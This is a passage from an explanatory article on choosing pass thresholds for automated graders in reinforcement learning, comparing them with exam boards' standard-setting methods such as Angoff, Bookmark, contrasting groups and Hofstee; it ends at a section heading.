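# Setting pass thresholds for automated graders used in reinforcement learning

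## What is a pass threshold, and how does it turn a score into a reward?

A pass threshold is the lowest score at which an automated grader counts an attempt as a success. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by collecting rewards, the threshold determines which attempts training encourages. Developers apply reinforcement learning to a language model after it has learned to write from a large body of text. They give it problems in mathematics, programming or medicine, let it attempt each one several times, score the attempts automatically, and adjust the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely.

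Someone has to decide the lowest score that counts as a success, because a score such as 0.7 doesn't by itself show whether an attempt succeeded. Examination boards have formal procedures for making the same decision when they set a pass mark, or cut score, while people who train models often just state a number.

### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the *policy* because it amounts to a rule that assigns a probability to every output it could produce. The *grader*, or verifier, is the program or second model that scores the policy's outputs. The most common method for training the policy on these scores is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which became popular after DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1.

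Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break one round of GRPO into four steps. The policy writes a group of outputs to the same prompt, independently of one another. The grader gives each output a reward. The training program then subtracts the group's mean reward from each output's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread. The result is the output's *advantage*:

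advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Finally, the program changes the model's parameters to make outputs with a positive advantage more probable and outputs with a negative advantage less probable, each in proportion to the size of its advantage.

Older methods train a second network, a critic, to predict how much reward to expect. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, explains that GRPO doesn't need one because it estimates the expected reward from the group itself. GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the policy and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, but neither involves the threshold. The advantages depend only on how rewards compare within the group, so adding ten to every reward, or doubling them all, leaves every advantage unchanged.

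### From a score to a pass

Graders produce different kinds of numbers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, sorts graders into answer checkers, which compare a final answer with a reference; execution-based checkers, which run the output, usually against a set of tests; and language models used as judges.

With a test suite, the natural score is the share of tests that a program passes. In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026), code receives its correctness reward only when it passes every test case. This is in effect a threshold of 100%, so a program that passes 19 of 20 tests receives the same correctness reward as one that passes none.

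When a reference answer can be worded in many ways, the score can measure how much the output overlaps with it. *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs* (2026), on models that answer questions about images, combines three measures: how close the output is in meaning to the reference answer, whether the two contradict each other, and how much the entities they mention overlap. An output above the threshold gets +1 and any other output gets −1. Since GRPO ignores the scale of the rewards, this has the same effect as 1 and 0. The threshold starts low and rises during training, with the aim that the model first acquires knowledge and then becomes precise.

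A rubric assigns points to criteria for judging an answer. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its rubric with the question of what to do when someone has chest pain. An answer earns 2 points for advising immediate emergency evaluation, 2 for mentioning a call to emergency services and 1 for naming the symptoms that make the case more urgent, while a criterion about unsafe medication instructions is worth −2. A judge model decides each criterion separately. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria the answer meets, but the points alone don't determine whether a score of 4 is a pass.

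A judge model can also supply a probability. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with TOPReward, a method for robots that uses a general vision-language model to judge whether a recording shows the completed task. The score comes from the probability that the model gives to the word "true". Alternatively, the judge can award a grade. In *Read Before You Use* (2026), a judge gives each answer 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the training uses that grade directly as the correctness reward, without a threshold.

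Rewards of that last kind, which keep the differences in score, are *graded* rewards. A *binary* reward throws the differences away. If s is the score and c the threshold, then

reward = 1 if s ≥ c, and 0 if s < c

Some systems require a score greater than the threshold, rather than at least equal to it. The difference hardly matters on a fine scale, but it does on the five-step scale above. With a threshold of 0.75, the top two grades pass under "at least", but only the top grade passes under "greater than".

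A grader that looks binary can contain a hidden threshold. Many answer checkers accept any number within some tolerance of the reference, which is a cutoff on the distance between the two. Gupta and Joshi report an audit that found a checker accepting answers off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. A tolerance of one part in ten thousand would produce exactly that pattern. Such a tolerance may be harmless for a physical measurement, but it is wrong for a problem that asks for an exact count, such as the number of ways to seat guests.

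### What the threshold does to the advantage

With a binary reward the GRPO formula becomes very simple, and Mroueh works it out. Let p be the share of the group that passes. The rewards are then ones and zeros with mean p. Their variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is p(1 − p)² from the passes plus (1 − p)p² from the fails, which comes to p(1 − p). The standard deviation is the square root of that. Putting a reward of 1 and then a reward of 0 into the formula gives

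advantage of a pass = (1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p)/p)

advantage of a fail = −p / √(p(1 − p)) = −√(p/(1 − p))

The score no longer appears in either line, so an output's advantage depends only on which side of the threshold it fell and how many other outputs in its group fell on the same side. When passes are rare, each pass gets a large push upward and each fail a small push downward. As passes become common, the upward pushes shrink and the downward ones grow, until each fail gets the larger push.

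In this invented example, eight outputs to one prompt score 0.92, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58, 0.49, 0.35 and 0.20. The table shows each output's advantage under three thresholds. The last column shows what its advantage would be if the raw score were the reward.

| Score | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.95 | Raw score as reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | +0.77 | +2.65 | 0 | +1.45 |
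| 0.81 | +0.77 | −0.38 | 0 | +0.96 |
| 0.74 | +0.77 | −0.38 | 0 | +0.65 |
| 0.66 | +0.77 | −0.38 | 0 | +0.29 |
| 0.58 | +0.77 | −0.38 | 0 | −0.06 |
| 0.49 | −1.29 | −0.38 | 0 | −0.46 |
| 0.35 | −1.29 | −0.38 | 0 | −1.08 |
| 0.20 | −1.29 | −0.38 | 0 | −1.75 |

At a threshold of 0.5, five of the eight outputs pass, so p is 0.625. The best output and the barely adequate one at 0.58 get the same advantage, although their scores differ by 0.34. The outputs at 0.58 and 0.49 differ by only 0.09, but their advantages differ by 2.07. If the grader's score for the same output varies by a few hundredths from run to run, luck partly determines which of those two is reinforced.

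With a threshold of 0.9, only the top output passes. It gets +2.65, more than three times what it got before, although its text and score haven't changed. The output at 0.81 now gets −0.38, the same as the one at 0.20, so the update pushes the policy away from its second-best attempt as hard as from its worst.

At a threshold of 0.95, none of the eight passes, so every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The policy learns nothing from this group, even though the grader accurately measured differences in quality. A threshold of 0.2 would have the same result because all eight would pass.

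Gupta and Joshi note that groups whose responses all pass or all fail are common even when the grader makes no mistakes. A variant of GRPO called DAPO filters these groups out. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division by the standard deviation, so a pass gets 1 − p and a fail gets −p, where p is the fraction of the group that passes. Those values are +0.375 and −0.625 at a threshold of 0.5, and +0.875 and −0.125 at 0.9. They are smaller in magnitude than with the division, but the threshold still determines which responses get the positive value, and a group in which nothing passes still produces no update.

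Mroueh proved that, in an idealised version of GRPO with a binary reward, the policy's probability of success settles above its starting level, provided the starting model sometimes succeeds. "Success" here means only that the output received a reward of 1. Gupta and Joshi conclude that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including mistakes. Lowering the threshold to accept sloppy answers should therefore produce more outputs that pass, but those outputs may be no better than sloppy.

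### When the verdict is wrong

A grader can make a mistake by passing a bad output (a *false positive*) or failing a good one (a *false negative*).

| | Grader passes it | Grader fails it |
|---|---|---|
| **Good output** | true positive | false negative |
| **Bad output** | false positive | true negative |

The true positive rate is the share of good outputs that pass, and the false positive rate is the share of bad outputs that pass. Subtracting the second from the first gives the *Youden index*, J, which statisticians devised for medical tests:

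J = true positive rate − false positive rate

A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader that passes everything or decides by coin toss has a J of 0, because good and bad outputs pass at the same rate. When J is negative, bad outputs pass more often than good ones. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, the sign of J determines whether training improves the policy or makes it worse.

Real graders vary considerably on this measure. Gupta and Joshi include a comparison on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, in which a rule-based checker failed 10.4% of correct answers and passed no incorrect ones, giving a J of about 0.90. A language model used as the grader failed 16.2% of correct answers and passed 33.6% of incorrect ones, for a J of about 0.50. In a test on different data, AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, passed only 2.0% of incorrect answers but failed 39.2% of correct ones,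 for a J of about 0.59.

All of this assumes that someone has decided what a good output is. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a correct final answer that rests on faulty reasoning. Passing it is a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning, but not if the designer only wants correct answers.

The error rates also depend on the threshold, even when the scores stay the same. Suppose an expert reads the eight outputs above and finds that those at 0.92, 0.81, 0.66 and 0.49 are good and the other four are bad. With the threshold at 0.5, three of the four good outputs pass and so do two of the four bad ones, so J is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. With the threshold at 0.9, one good output passes and no bad ones do, so J is 0.25 − 0 = 0.25. J is the same even though the lower threshold produces one false negative and two false positives, while the higher one produces three false negatives. At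 0.8, J would be 0.5, and at 0.95, where nothing passes, it would be 0. So a statement such as "this judge has a false positive rate of 5%" means little for a grader that produces scores, unless it includes the threshold.

### Two thresholds in use

Two robotics papers from 2026 give little justification for their pass thresholds, even though much depends on those thresholds. Neither paper's system trains with GRPO, but both turn a success score into a verdict as described above.

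Johannsmeier and Narang (2026), in *PAKT*, trained a robot arm to fit parts together, such as a computer memory module into its slot. A classifier takes images from the robot's wrist cameras and returns a success score between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 when the score exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. They trained a separate classifier for each of four tasks and used the same threshold for all of them, though 0.85 may not mean the same degree of success in each. They give no reason for choosing 0.85, test no alternatives, and report no error rates for the classifiers, but they say their reward design follows an earlier system, HIL-SERL. To reduce false positives, they trained each classifier on about 4,500 images, including deliberate near misses such as a half-inserted part.

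The finished policies succeeded in 98% to 100% of test runs, so a threshold of 0.85 was evidently good enough for these tasks. It is unclear whether 0.7 would have trained the robot faster, or 0.95 more reliably.

Robometer, by Liang and colleagues, is a general reward model for robots. For each frame of a video, it estimates how far the task has progressed and the probability that the robot has succeeded. In one experiment, a robot arm learned to move a bowl from a dish rack to a table, and an episode ended as a success once the estimated success probability exceeded 0.6. A separate test of failure detection used a success threshold of 0.5. Liang and colleagues don't explain how they chose either threshold or why the two differ.

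The threshold in the bowl experiment mattered less than the one in PAKT, because the robot also received the progress estimate as a graded reward at every step. The threshold still determined when the episode ended, and with it the penalty of 1 point per step. Liang and colleagues counted the verdicts during training and found 18 true positives and no false positives. A rival reward model, RoboReward, which counted a success when it awarded 5 out of 5, had 6 true positives and 45 false positives. The lack of false positives at 0.6 is decent evidence that the threshold was not too lenient for this task. The counts don't show whether it was too strict, because they leave out the successes that the model missed, which are also needed to calculate the Youden index.

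Liang and colleagues did follow a procedure for another cutoff in the same project. Many recordings in their training data continue after the robot has finished, so they needed a point at which to treat the task as complete. They watched ten recordings from each source, marked the frame at which the robot had carried out the instruction, and set the cutoff at the point where the task was complete in nine in ten recordings. This took about two minutes per source.

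## How do exam boards decide where a pass begins?

An examination board sets a pass mark by assembling a panel of experts, who agree on what a candidate who only just deserves to pass can do and then work out what that candidate would score. Specialists in educational measurement call this *standard setting*. Watching ten recordings and marking the moment when each task is complete is a small version of the same process. *Setting Passing Scores* (Cizek, 1996) mentions a 1986 guide that listed 38 methods, though three or four accounted for nearly all the use.

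### Why "70% correct" is not a standard

The alternative is to pick a round number. In *Standards and Criteria*, Glass (1976) recalls conversations with measurement experts who did this. One always required correct answers to two-thirds of the questions because he was a "liberal guy", another required 70%, and a third was proud of requiring 90%. None of them considered how hard the questions would be.

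Glass uses two questions from the Stanford Reading Test to show why question difficulty matters when setting a pass mark. Both test whether second-grade pupils recognise the letters "ir" in a printed word. When the examiner read out "firm" and the choices were "firm", "form" and "farm", 56% of pupils chose correctly. When the word was "girl" and the choices were "goal", "girl" and "grill", 88% did. The average pupil would get 5 or 6 right on ten questions as hard as "firm", and about 9 on ten as easy as "girl". With a pass mark of 8, that pupil would fail the first test and pass the second.

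Fixed percentages are still common. Candidates for a Korean medical licence need 60% of the marks on the written examination, and at least 40% in each subject. Kim, Kang and Park (2022), in *Possibility of independent use of the yes/no Angoff and Hofstee methods*, describe the 60% as a convention with no basis in measurement. It can still work tolerably if the question writers aim for a paper on which an adequate candidate gets about 60%. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of standard-setting methods for the Korean Radiological Technologist Licensing Examination*, say that Korean examination committees do keep the fixed score in mind. But the real standard then depends on how difficult the questions are, which the fixed percentage doesn't show.

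### Ranking candidates or judging them

A board can allow for a hard paper by comparing candidates with each other. It might put the pass mark one standard deviation below the mean, so that about 16% of candidates fail if the scores follow a bell curve. The pass mark then falls when the paper is hard, but it also falls when the candidates are weak, and each person's result depends on who else sat the examination. Glass gives the example of a Californian examination that allowed students over 16 to leave high school early. Its pass mark was the median score of graduating seniors.

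Specialists call this a *relative* standard. An *absolute* standard depends only on what the candidate can do. The official guidance for professional licences favours absolute standards. The 1999 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional bodies publish together, advises licensing boards to base the pass level on the knowledge and skills the occupation needs, and not to adjust it to control how many people pass (quoted in Cizek, Bunch and Koons, 2004, *Setting Performance Standards*).

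The separation is never complete, because experts' ideas of what people should do depend on what they have seen people do. Zieky and Perie point out in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement* that nobody would require students to run a three-minute mile to count as proficient in physical education.

Cizek explains the two parts of an absolute standard with a distinction made by the measurement theorist Michael Kane. The *performance standard* is the lowest level of performance adequate for some purpose. The *passing score*, or cut score, is the point on the score scale that represents that level. For a driving test, "joins a motorway without forcing other drivers to brake" could be part of the performance standard, and 43 out of 50 could be the cut score.

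Most methods turn a performance standard into a pass mark by using a *borderline candidate*, a person whose skill is exactly at the standard. Zieky and Perie place this person at the point where the best candidate who deserves to fail is indistinguishable from the worst who deserves to pass. A typical passing candidate is too far above the standard to serve this purpose. Panels usually write their own description of the borderline candidate. Park's panel of radiology teachers pictured someone who had worked for one day since getting a licence. In *Standard setting for dental knowledge tests* (Ho, Abu Kassim and colleagues, 2025), judges at a Malaysian dental school settled on someone who knew just enough to practise safely and meet the aims of the course.

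### The Angoff method

The most widely used method began as a footnote in a 1971 handbook chapter, which Angoff (1984) republished as the book *Scales, Norms, and Equivalent Scores*. For each question, a panellist pictures a borderline candidate and estimates the probability that this candidate would answer correctly. Panellists who find probabilities awkward can instead imagine 100 borderline candidates and say how many would answer correctly. The panellist's cut score is the sum of these probabilities, which is the score a borderline candidate should get on average.

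The method works for anything that an examiner marks as met or not met. Suppose a practical examination has five criteria, each worth one point, and a panellist judges that a borderline candidate would meet them with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The cut is then

0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 3.2 out of 5

Three more panellists do the same:

| Criterion | Panellist 1 | Panellist 2 | Panellist 3 | Panellist 4 |
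|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| E | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Cut | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 4.4 |

The mean of the four cuts is 3.35. Panellist 4 is much stricter than the others, which raises the mean. The median and the trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest cuts, are both 3.1. Zieky and Perie accept all three averages, but they recommend telling panellists beforehand if the board will use a trimmed mean, so that the strictest and most lenient don't feel singled out.

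Candidates can't score 3.2 on this examination, so the pass mark has to be rounded, and Cizek advises rounding up. Rounding hardly matters on a 100-mark paper, where neighbouring marks are very close together, but it has a large effect when there are only five criteria. A borderline candidate should have about an even chance of passing. With Panellist 1's probabilities, and assuming that success on one criterion doesn't affect success on another, a borderline candidate would pass only 39% of the time if the mark were rounded up to 4, and 77% of the time if it were rounded down to 3.

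For essays and other answers that earn several marks, panellists estimate the average mark that borderline candidates would get.

Boards now mostly use *modified* Angoff methods, a loose term that usually means several rounds of estimates with discussion in between. In Zieky and Perie's recommended procedure, each panelist shows an estimate for a question. If the estimates are within about ten percentage points of each other, the panel moves on. Otherwise, someone with a high estimate and someone with a low one explain their reasons, and anyone may then change their number, though the panel doesn't have to agree.

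Kim and colleagues studied 14 doctors setting a cut score for the 320-question 2022 Korean medical licensing examination over five rounds, which took 800 minutes in total. The doctors used a yes/no method, in which each panellist judges only whether a borderline candidate would answer a question correctly. Their average cut score fell from 217 to 207, 200, 200 and finally 199, and the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in that average, fell from 4.5 to 0.9. The pass rate rose from 88.2% to 95.1%, or about 230 more of the 3,305 people who sat the examination.

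The panellists' final agreement is less impressive than it looks, because they were no longer judging independently. From the second round on, they had seen each other's cuts and the pass rate that would follow. They also finished close to the existing pass mark of 192, which they presumably knew. Discussion may have corrected misunderstandings or drawn everyone towards a comfortable result, and the spread would have shrunk in either case.

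The yes/no version is easier to do, but it can distort the total. If a borderline candidate has a 60% chance of answering each of ten questions correctly, the expected score is 6, but a panellist who says "yes" whenever success is more likely than failure will set the cut at 10.

A deeper problem with Angoff methods is that people may be unable to make the estimates they require. *Reconsidering the Cut Score of Korean National Medical Licensing Examination* (Ahn and Ahn, 2007) calls the task practically impossible. *Standard setting in Australian medical schools* (Ward, Chiavaroli and colleagues, 2018) compared ratings from nine schools, most of which used a form of Angoff, with the results of 2,606 students on the same 49 questions. The panels expected too much of borderline students on hard questions and too little on easy ones. The comparison is imperfect because the results covered all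 students rather than just borderline ones. But one school's panel rated 39 of the 49 questions at 50%, which suggests that it couldn't tell how the questions differed in difficulty. The panels' overestimates and underestimates would partly cancel on an exam with a balance of hard and easy questions, but they would set the pass mark too high on a hard exam and too low on an easy one.

Boards often show panellists how past candidates did on each question. This data may replace the panellists' judgement instead of informing it. Ho and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment in which judges changed their estimates to fit the performance data they saw, even when the experimenters had falsified it.

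### The Bookmark method

In the Bookmark method, which dates from the 1990s, panellists make yes-or-no judgements instead of estimating probabilities. The board prints the questions in a booklet, ordered from easiest to hardest according to real candidates' results. Each panellist starts at the front, decides whether a borderline candidate would be likely to answer each question correctly, and places a bookmark where the answer changes from yes to no. Panellists then compare bookmarks, usually see the pass rates that would result, and can move their bookmarks.

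To convert a bookmark into a score, statisticians use *item response theory*, a family of models that put the ability of candidates and the difficulty of questions on one scale. In the simplest model, a candidate of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

"Likely" conventionally means a probability of 0.67. Setting P to r and solving for θ gives the ability of the borderline candidate:

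θ = b + ln(r / (1 − r))

With r = 0.67, θ is 0.71 units above the difficulty of the bookmarked question. Each panellist's cut score is the expected total on the whole examination for a candidate of this ability, and the panel's cut score is usually the median of these totals.

One weakness of the method is that the pass mark depends on how the board defines "likely". If the board had defined it as a probability of 0.5, the same bookmark would give a θ 0.71 units lower, and a lower pass mark. Panellists should compensate by putting their bookmarks further into the booklet, but they would probably not move them by exactly the right amount. The method also requires enough earlier results to order the questions, and panellists may disagree with that order. A panellist who thinks a borderline candidate would get question 30 wrong but questions 31 to 35 right has no good place to put a bookmark.

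### Judging people instead of questions

The *borderline group* method uses real borderline candidates, whereas Angoff and Bookmark panels imagine one. Judges who know the candidates' work, or who watch them perform, pick out those who are neither clearly adequate nor clearly inadequate. The median score of that group becomes the cut score. Zieky and Perie strongly recommend hiding the scores from the judges, who might otherwise use the first few candidates' scores as a standard for everyone else.

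Borderline candidates are usually scarce, and judges tend to call candidates borderline because those candidates are hard to assess. If scores in the borderline group are widely spread, something has gone wrong.

Rostoker, Guillois and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a minimum passing score for the rating scale in simulation training*, tried the method on 40 learners practising a procedure for giving premature babies a drug through a thin tube. Two judges rated each performance as a fail, borderline or a pass. They both called 13 performances borderline, and they disagreed about 8. The borderline performances scored from 22 to 35 out of 50, a wide range for a group supposedly at the same level. Rostoker and colleagues report a cut of 31.70, but their table gives this as the mean of all 40 performances. The mean of the borderline group was 29.42, or 59%.

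The *contrasting groups* method avoids the problem of having too few borderline candidates. Judges sort candidates into qualified and unqualified, again without seeing their scores. The board then calculates the percentage of candidates at each score who are qualified, and smooths the results because percentages based on few candidates are erratic. The percentage should rise with the score, and the board usually sets the cut where it reaches half.

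Half is the right proportion only if the two possible mistakes are equally bad. Suppose a share q of the candidates at some score are qualified, and passing an unqualified person is k times as bad as failing a qualified one. Passing everybody at that score does harm of k(1 − q) per candidate, and failing everybody does harm of q. These are equal when

q = k / (k + 1)

If passing an unqualified candidate is as bad as failing a qualified one, k is 1 and the cut is the score at which half the candidates are qualified. If passing an unqualified candidate is twice as bad, the cut rises to the score at which two-thirds are qualified, and if it is three times as bad, to the score at which three-quarters are. An exam for airline pilots would need a large k. For a test that decides who gets extra teaching, k could be below 1, because failing a qualified student might waste an expensive course.

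Zieky and Perie think this method has the best theoretical justification, and it is the only one they describe that lets a board estimate how often each mistake will happen. But it needs a lot of judging. They suggest at least 100 candidates in each group as a reasonable goal.

The method also relies on putting people in the right group. To apply it, Rostoker and colleagues sorted learners by experience instead of asking judges to sort them. They counted anyone who had done the procedure more than five times as experienced, and set the cut at 33 out of 50, where the score curves of the 6 experienced learners and 34 novices crossed. When they instead defined experience as having done more than ten intubations, a related procedure, the experienced group grew to 17 people and the cut moved to 31. People who have done a procedure often aren't necessarily good at it, and six people are too few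 to draw a reliable curve.

For essays and portfolios, exam boards can use a method called *Body of Work*. Judges read complete sets of a candidate's answers and assign each set to a level. After practising on a few, they sort about 30 sets from across the score range, which shows roughly where their verdicts change. They then sort another 20 to 30 from that part of the range, where the right level is least clear, to place the boundary more exactly.

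### The Hofstee compromise

A panel can follow any of these methods and produce a pass mark that would fail half the country's new doctors. In the early 1980s Willem Hofstee, a Dutch psychologist, suggested asking panellists directly what they could live with. They answer four questions:

- What is the lowest cut score you would accept, even if everyone failed?
- What is the highest cut score you would accept, even if everyone passed?
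- What is the lowest acceptable failure rate?
- What is the highest acceptable failure rate?

The board averages the answers and draws a graph with the cut score along the bottom and the failure rate up the side. It draws a straight line from the point for the lowest cut and highest failure rate to the point for the highest cut and lowest failure rate. Then it adds a curve showing how many candidates would fail at each cut, and sets the pass mark where the line and the curve meet.

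After two rounds of the yes/no Angoff procedure, the doctors in Kim's study also said they would accept cuts between 60.6% and 66.7% and failure rates between 3.4% and 10.1%. The line crossed the curve at a cut of 63.8%, or 204 marks out of 320, where 6.7% of candidates failed.

The calculation takes minutes, but the result depends partly on who sat the examination, so a stronger group would face a higher pass mark. This seems to conflict with the 1999 guidance against adjusting licensing standards to control the number who pass. The line and the curve may also not meet if candidates do much better or worse than the panel thought possible. Park and colleagues prefer to use Hofstee to check a pass mark the panel has already set by another method.

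### How much the answers differ

Park's study shows why a check is useful. The same six professors applied four methods to the same 250 questions in one day. In the Ebel method, one of the four, panellists sort questions by difficulty and importance, then estimate how a borderline candidate would do on each kind.

| Method | Cut score | Candidates who would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Angoff | 71.3% | 970 (37.0%) |
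| Bookmark | 64.5% | 593 (22.6%) |
| Ebel | 62.2% | 532 (20.3%) |
| Hofstee | 62.0% | 532 (20.3%) |

Choosing Angoff over Ebel would have failed 438 more people. The professors said they would accept a pass mark of at most 70%, so their own Angoff estimates produced one they considered too high. They had no data on how candidates had done on each question when they made those estimates, which may explain part of the gap.

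Glass reports a larger difference from a 1976 experiment in which eight judges set standards for a 180-question professional examination. They set the pass mark at 69% with the Ebel method and 46% with Nedelsky's. In Nedelsky's method, panellists cross out the answers that a borderline candidate would recognise as wrong and assume the candidate guesses among the rest. Assuming that scores followed a bell curve and the questions were of average difficulty, Glass estimated that 7% of candidates would pass under the Ebel standard and 63% under the Nedelsky standard.

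Perhaps we shouldn't expect the methods to agree, since they involve different tasks. Robert Brennan, a measurement theorist quoted in *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method*, saw little logical or empirical reason to expect them to converge. Disagreement between two panels using the same method is more worrying. Ho and colleagues divided 12 dental teachers into two panels, matched for experience, seniority and other characteristics, and had both apply a modified Angoff method to the same 20 multiple-choice questions. The median pass marks were 49.75% and 66.13%, so a student would need 10 correct answers to pass by one panel's standard and 14 by the other's.

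The judges' ratings agreed well within each of those panels, so a board that had convened only one panel would have seen no sign of the problem. Boards often convene only one because experts are expensive, as Clauser, Margolis and Clauser (2014) observe in *An Examination of the Replicability of Angoff Standard Setting Results*.

Panels can agree much more closely. On short-answer questions, Ho's two panels set pass marks of 51.75% and 58%, a difference that could easily be chance with so few judges. Ho and colleagues also cite a study of nine American teacher-licensing tests, in which separate panels of 14 to 23 people set nearly the same pass marks, and a study of two medical examinations, in which four panels were highly consistent. The medical panels could see how difficult each question had been for real candidates, which probably helped. Ho's judges were beginners without that information,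 and each panel had only six of them, whereas Zieky and Perie recommend 10 to 15. A bigger, better-informed panel can therefore probably avoid a gap of 16 points, but a board can only find out whether it has by asking a second panel.

### Is any pass mark more than arbitrary?

Glass called the choice of a pass mark "judgmental, capricious, and essentially unexamined". His monograph appeared as an article in 1978 and started a short, fierce argument about whether setting standards could count as science.

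Glass argued that skill increases gradually, and he saw no reason to think that some point on the scale separates the competent from the incompetent. He compared "minimal competence" with the "minimal lethal dose", an idea that toxicologists had given up because no dose kills nearly every animal while a slightly smaller one kills none. Similarly, if someone names a minimum reading level for succeeding as a parent, it will be easy to find successful parents who read below it.

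In Glass's view, more elaborate methods only move the arbitrary choice to an earlier step. Comparing qualified and unqualified people only helps if someone has already decided who is qualified, and that decision needs a justification too. Weighing the two kinds of mistake against each other requires someone to decide how many wrongly failed candidates are as bad as one wrongly passed.

Glass also thought that arbitrary cutoffs did harm. In 1975, a Florida school district replaced its definition of intellectual disability, an IQ below 75, with several measures, each with its own cutoff. Few children fell below every cutoff, so large numbers of pupils moved into ordinary classes that September. Their new teachers had no training or materials for them, and after a chaotic month the district went back to the old rule. Glass recommended looking at whether results were getting better or worse instead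 of using absolute standards, but admitted that someone would still have to decide how big a decline was too big.

James Popham, one of the educators Glass had criticised, replied that a standard can rest on judgement without being capricious. In *Cut scores and democracy*, Dorn also finds a more practical argument in the replies by Popham and the philosopher Michael Scriven, that cut scores are justified by their use in improving education. Dorn isn't sure this summary is fair to them.

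Kane's distinction between the performance standard and the passing score makes the first of these replies more precise. Whether a new radiographer should be able to position a patient without help is a policy question that statistics can't settle. Once people have decided that, whether those who score just above the cut can do it is a factual question. A cut score can therefore be wrong even if no true cut score exists.

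Panels set a pass mark by translating a policy into a point on a scale. They don't discover a boundary that already exists, and the profession has largely accepted this part of Glass's argument. Cizek and colleagues call it a widely accepted principle. Cizek compares the process to due process in law, where a decision gets its authority from people following reasonable rules properly. A panel's figure is only a recommendation, and the board that has to answer for the result can change it.

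Glass's alternative doesn't work for licences, because an examiner who knows that this year's trainee pilots are better than last year's still doesn't know which of them should fly. Somebody has to set the pass mark, and a panel with a written standard is better than an expert who picks 70% because it sounds right. The Florida district could have avoided its chaos by counting how many pupils would move before it adopted the new rule. Hofstee's questions about failure rates build in this kind of check.

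But a careful procedure is only a partial defence of a pass mark, because two panels can follow the same procedure and set different marks. Neither of Ho's dental panels was capricious. Both had the same training, the same written instructions and three rounds of ratings, yet a student with 12 correct answers out of 20 would have passed under one panel's mark and failed under the other's.

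## How can a threshold be chosen for an automated grader?

A panel could set a grader's pass threshold much as it sets the pass mark for an exam. It would agree on what a barely acceptable output looks like, then measure how the grader scores such outputs. No published training run appears to have done this, so applying exam boards' methods to reinforcement learning is an extrapolation. However, researchers have tried parts of the process, and the arithmetic is the same in both fields.

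### Describing a borderline output

Two recent benchmarks, which test finished AI systems rather than train them, connect a pass rule to a description of acceptable work in different ways. In *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of everyday digital tasks, work passes if it scores at least 85% overall and no part of the rubric scores below 3 out of 5. An overall 85% corresponds to an average of 4.25 on the five-point scale, so passing work has to be better than "good" on average.

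*MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of building financial spreadsheets, bases its pass rule on professional practice. A spreadsheet passes if its final results are correct and it follows the conventions that practitioners learn, with a limited number of violations allowed at each level of importance. This nearly describes a borderline spreadsheet, which has the right figures but breaks a few conventions. The allowance also compensates for occasional mistakes by the judge model, but this mixes the standard with measurement error, which exam boards try to keep separate. If a more accurate judge replaced the current one, the same allowance would let more real violations through.

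A description for training would have to be more specific than "good", and would probably differ for each kind of prompt. For the question about chest pain, it might describe an answer that sends the person to emergency care at once and contains nothing dangerous, but is vague about which symptoms matter. Once experts agree on that description, they can look for the score such an answer gets.

### Sorting a sample of outputs

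The contrasting groups method, in which judges sort candidates into qualified and unqualified, seems to transfer best from exams to automated graders. An exam board may struggle to find enough candidates near the boundary, but a policy can generate thousands of outputs, so the only limit is how many the experts have time to judge.

The developers would first have the policy answer the prompts it is about to train on, then run the grader on the answers. They would sample answers from across the score range, taking extra from the region where good and bad ones overlap. Experts would then sort the sample into good and bad. The developers would plot the share of good answers at each score, as an exam board does, and read the threshold from the curve.

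Taking extra outputs from the middle of the score range doesn't bias this curve, because the curve describes each score separately. The extra outputs do distort the true and false positive rates, and therefore the Youden index J, unless the developers weight the outputs back to their original proportions.

The threshold should be set using the grader's own scores, because a pass mark that humans chose for human markers may mean something else on the grader's scale. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) applied a pass mark of 600 to essays from ENEM, Brazil's school-leaving exam. With the harshest of the cheap judge models, 56% of all essays passed by the reference scores but failed by the judge's. Correcting for the judge's average harshness, using 100 essays with known reference scores, reduced this to 10%. However, another 16% now passed when they should have failed, so the judge still misclassified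 about a quarter of all essays. Experts sorting real outputs would find the right threshold on the judge's scale, but moving the threshold couldn't remove the remaining disagreement.

The biggest difference from an examination is that the policy changes in response to the threshold. Students also prepare for the test they expect, but training shifts a policy towards whatever passes after every batch of verdicts. The experts labelled outputs that the policy produced before training. Rad and colleagues note that a grader's true and false positive rates may drift as training proceeds, so a well-chosen threshold can become a poor one.

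A developer also doesn't have to be fair to outputs in the way a licensing board has to be fair to doctors. Failing a good output matters only through its effect on the policy, so the developer can set the threshold above or below the level that would satisfy a user if that trains a better model.

### Applying the Angoff method to a rubric

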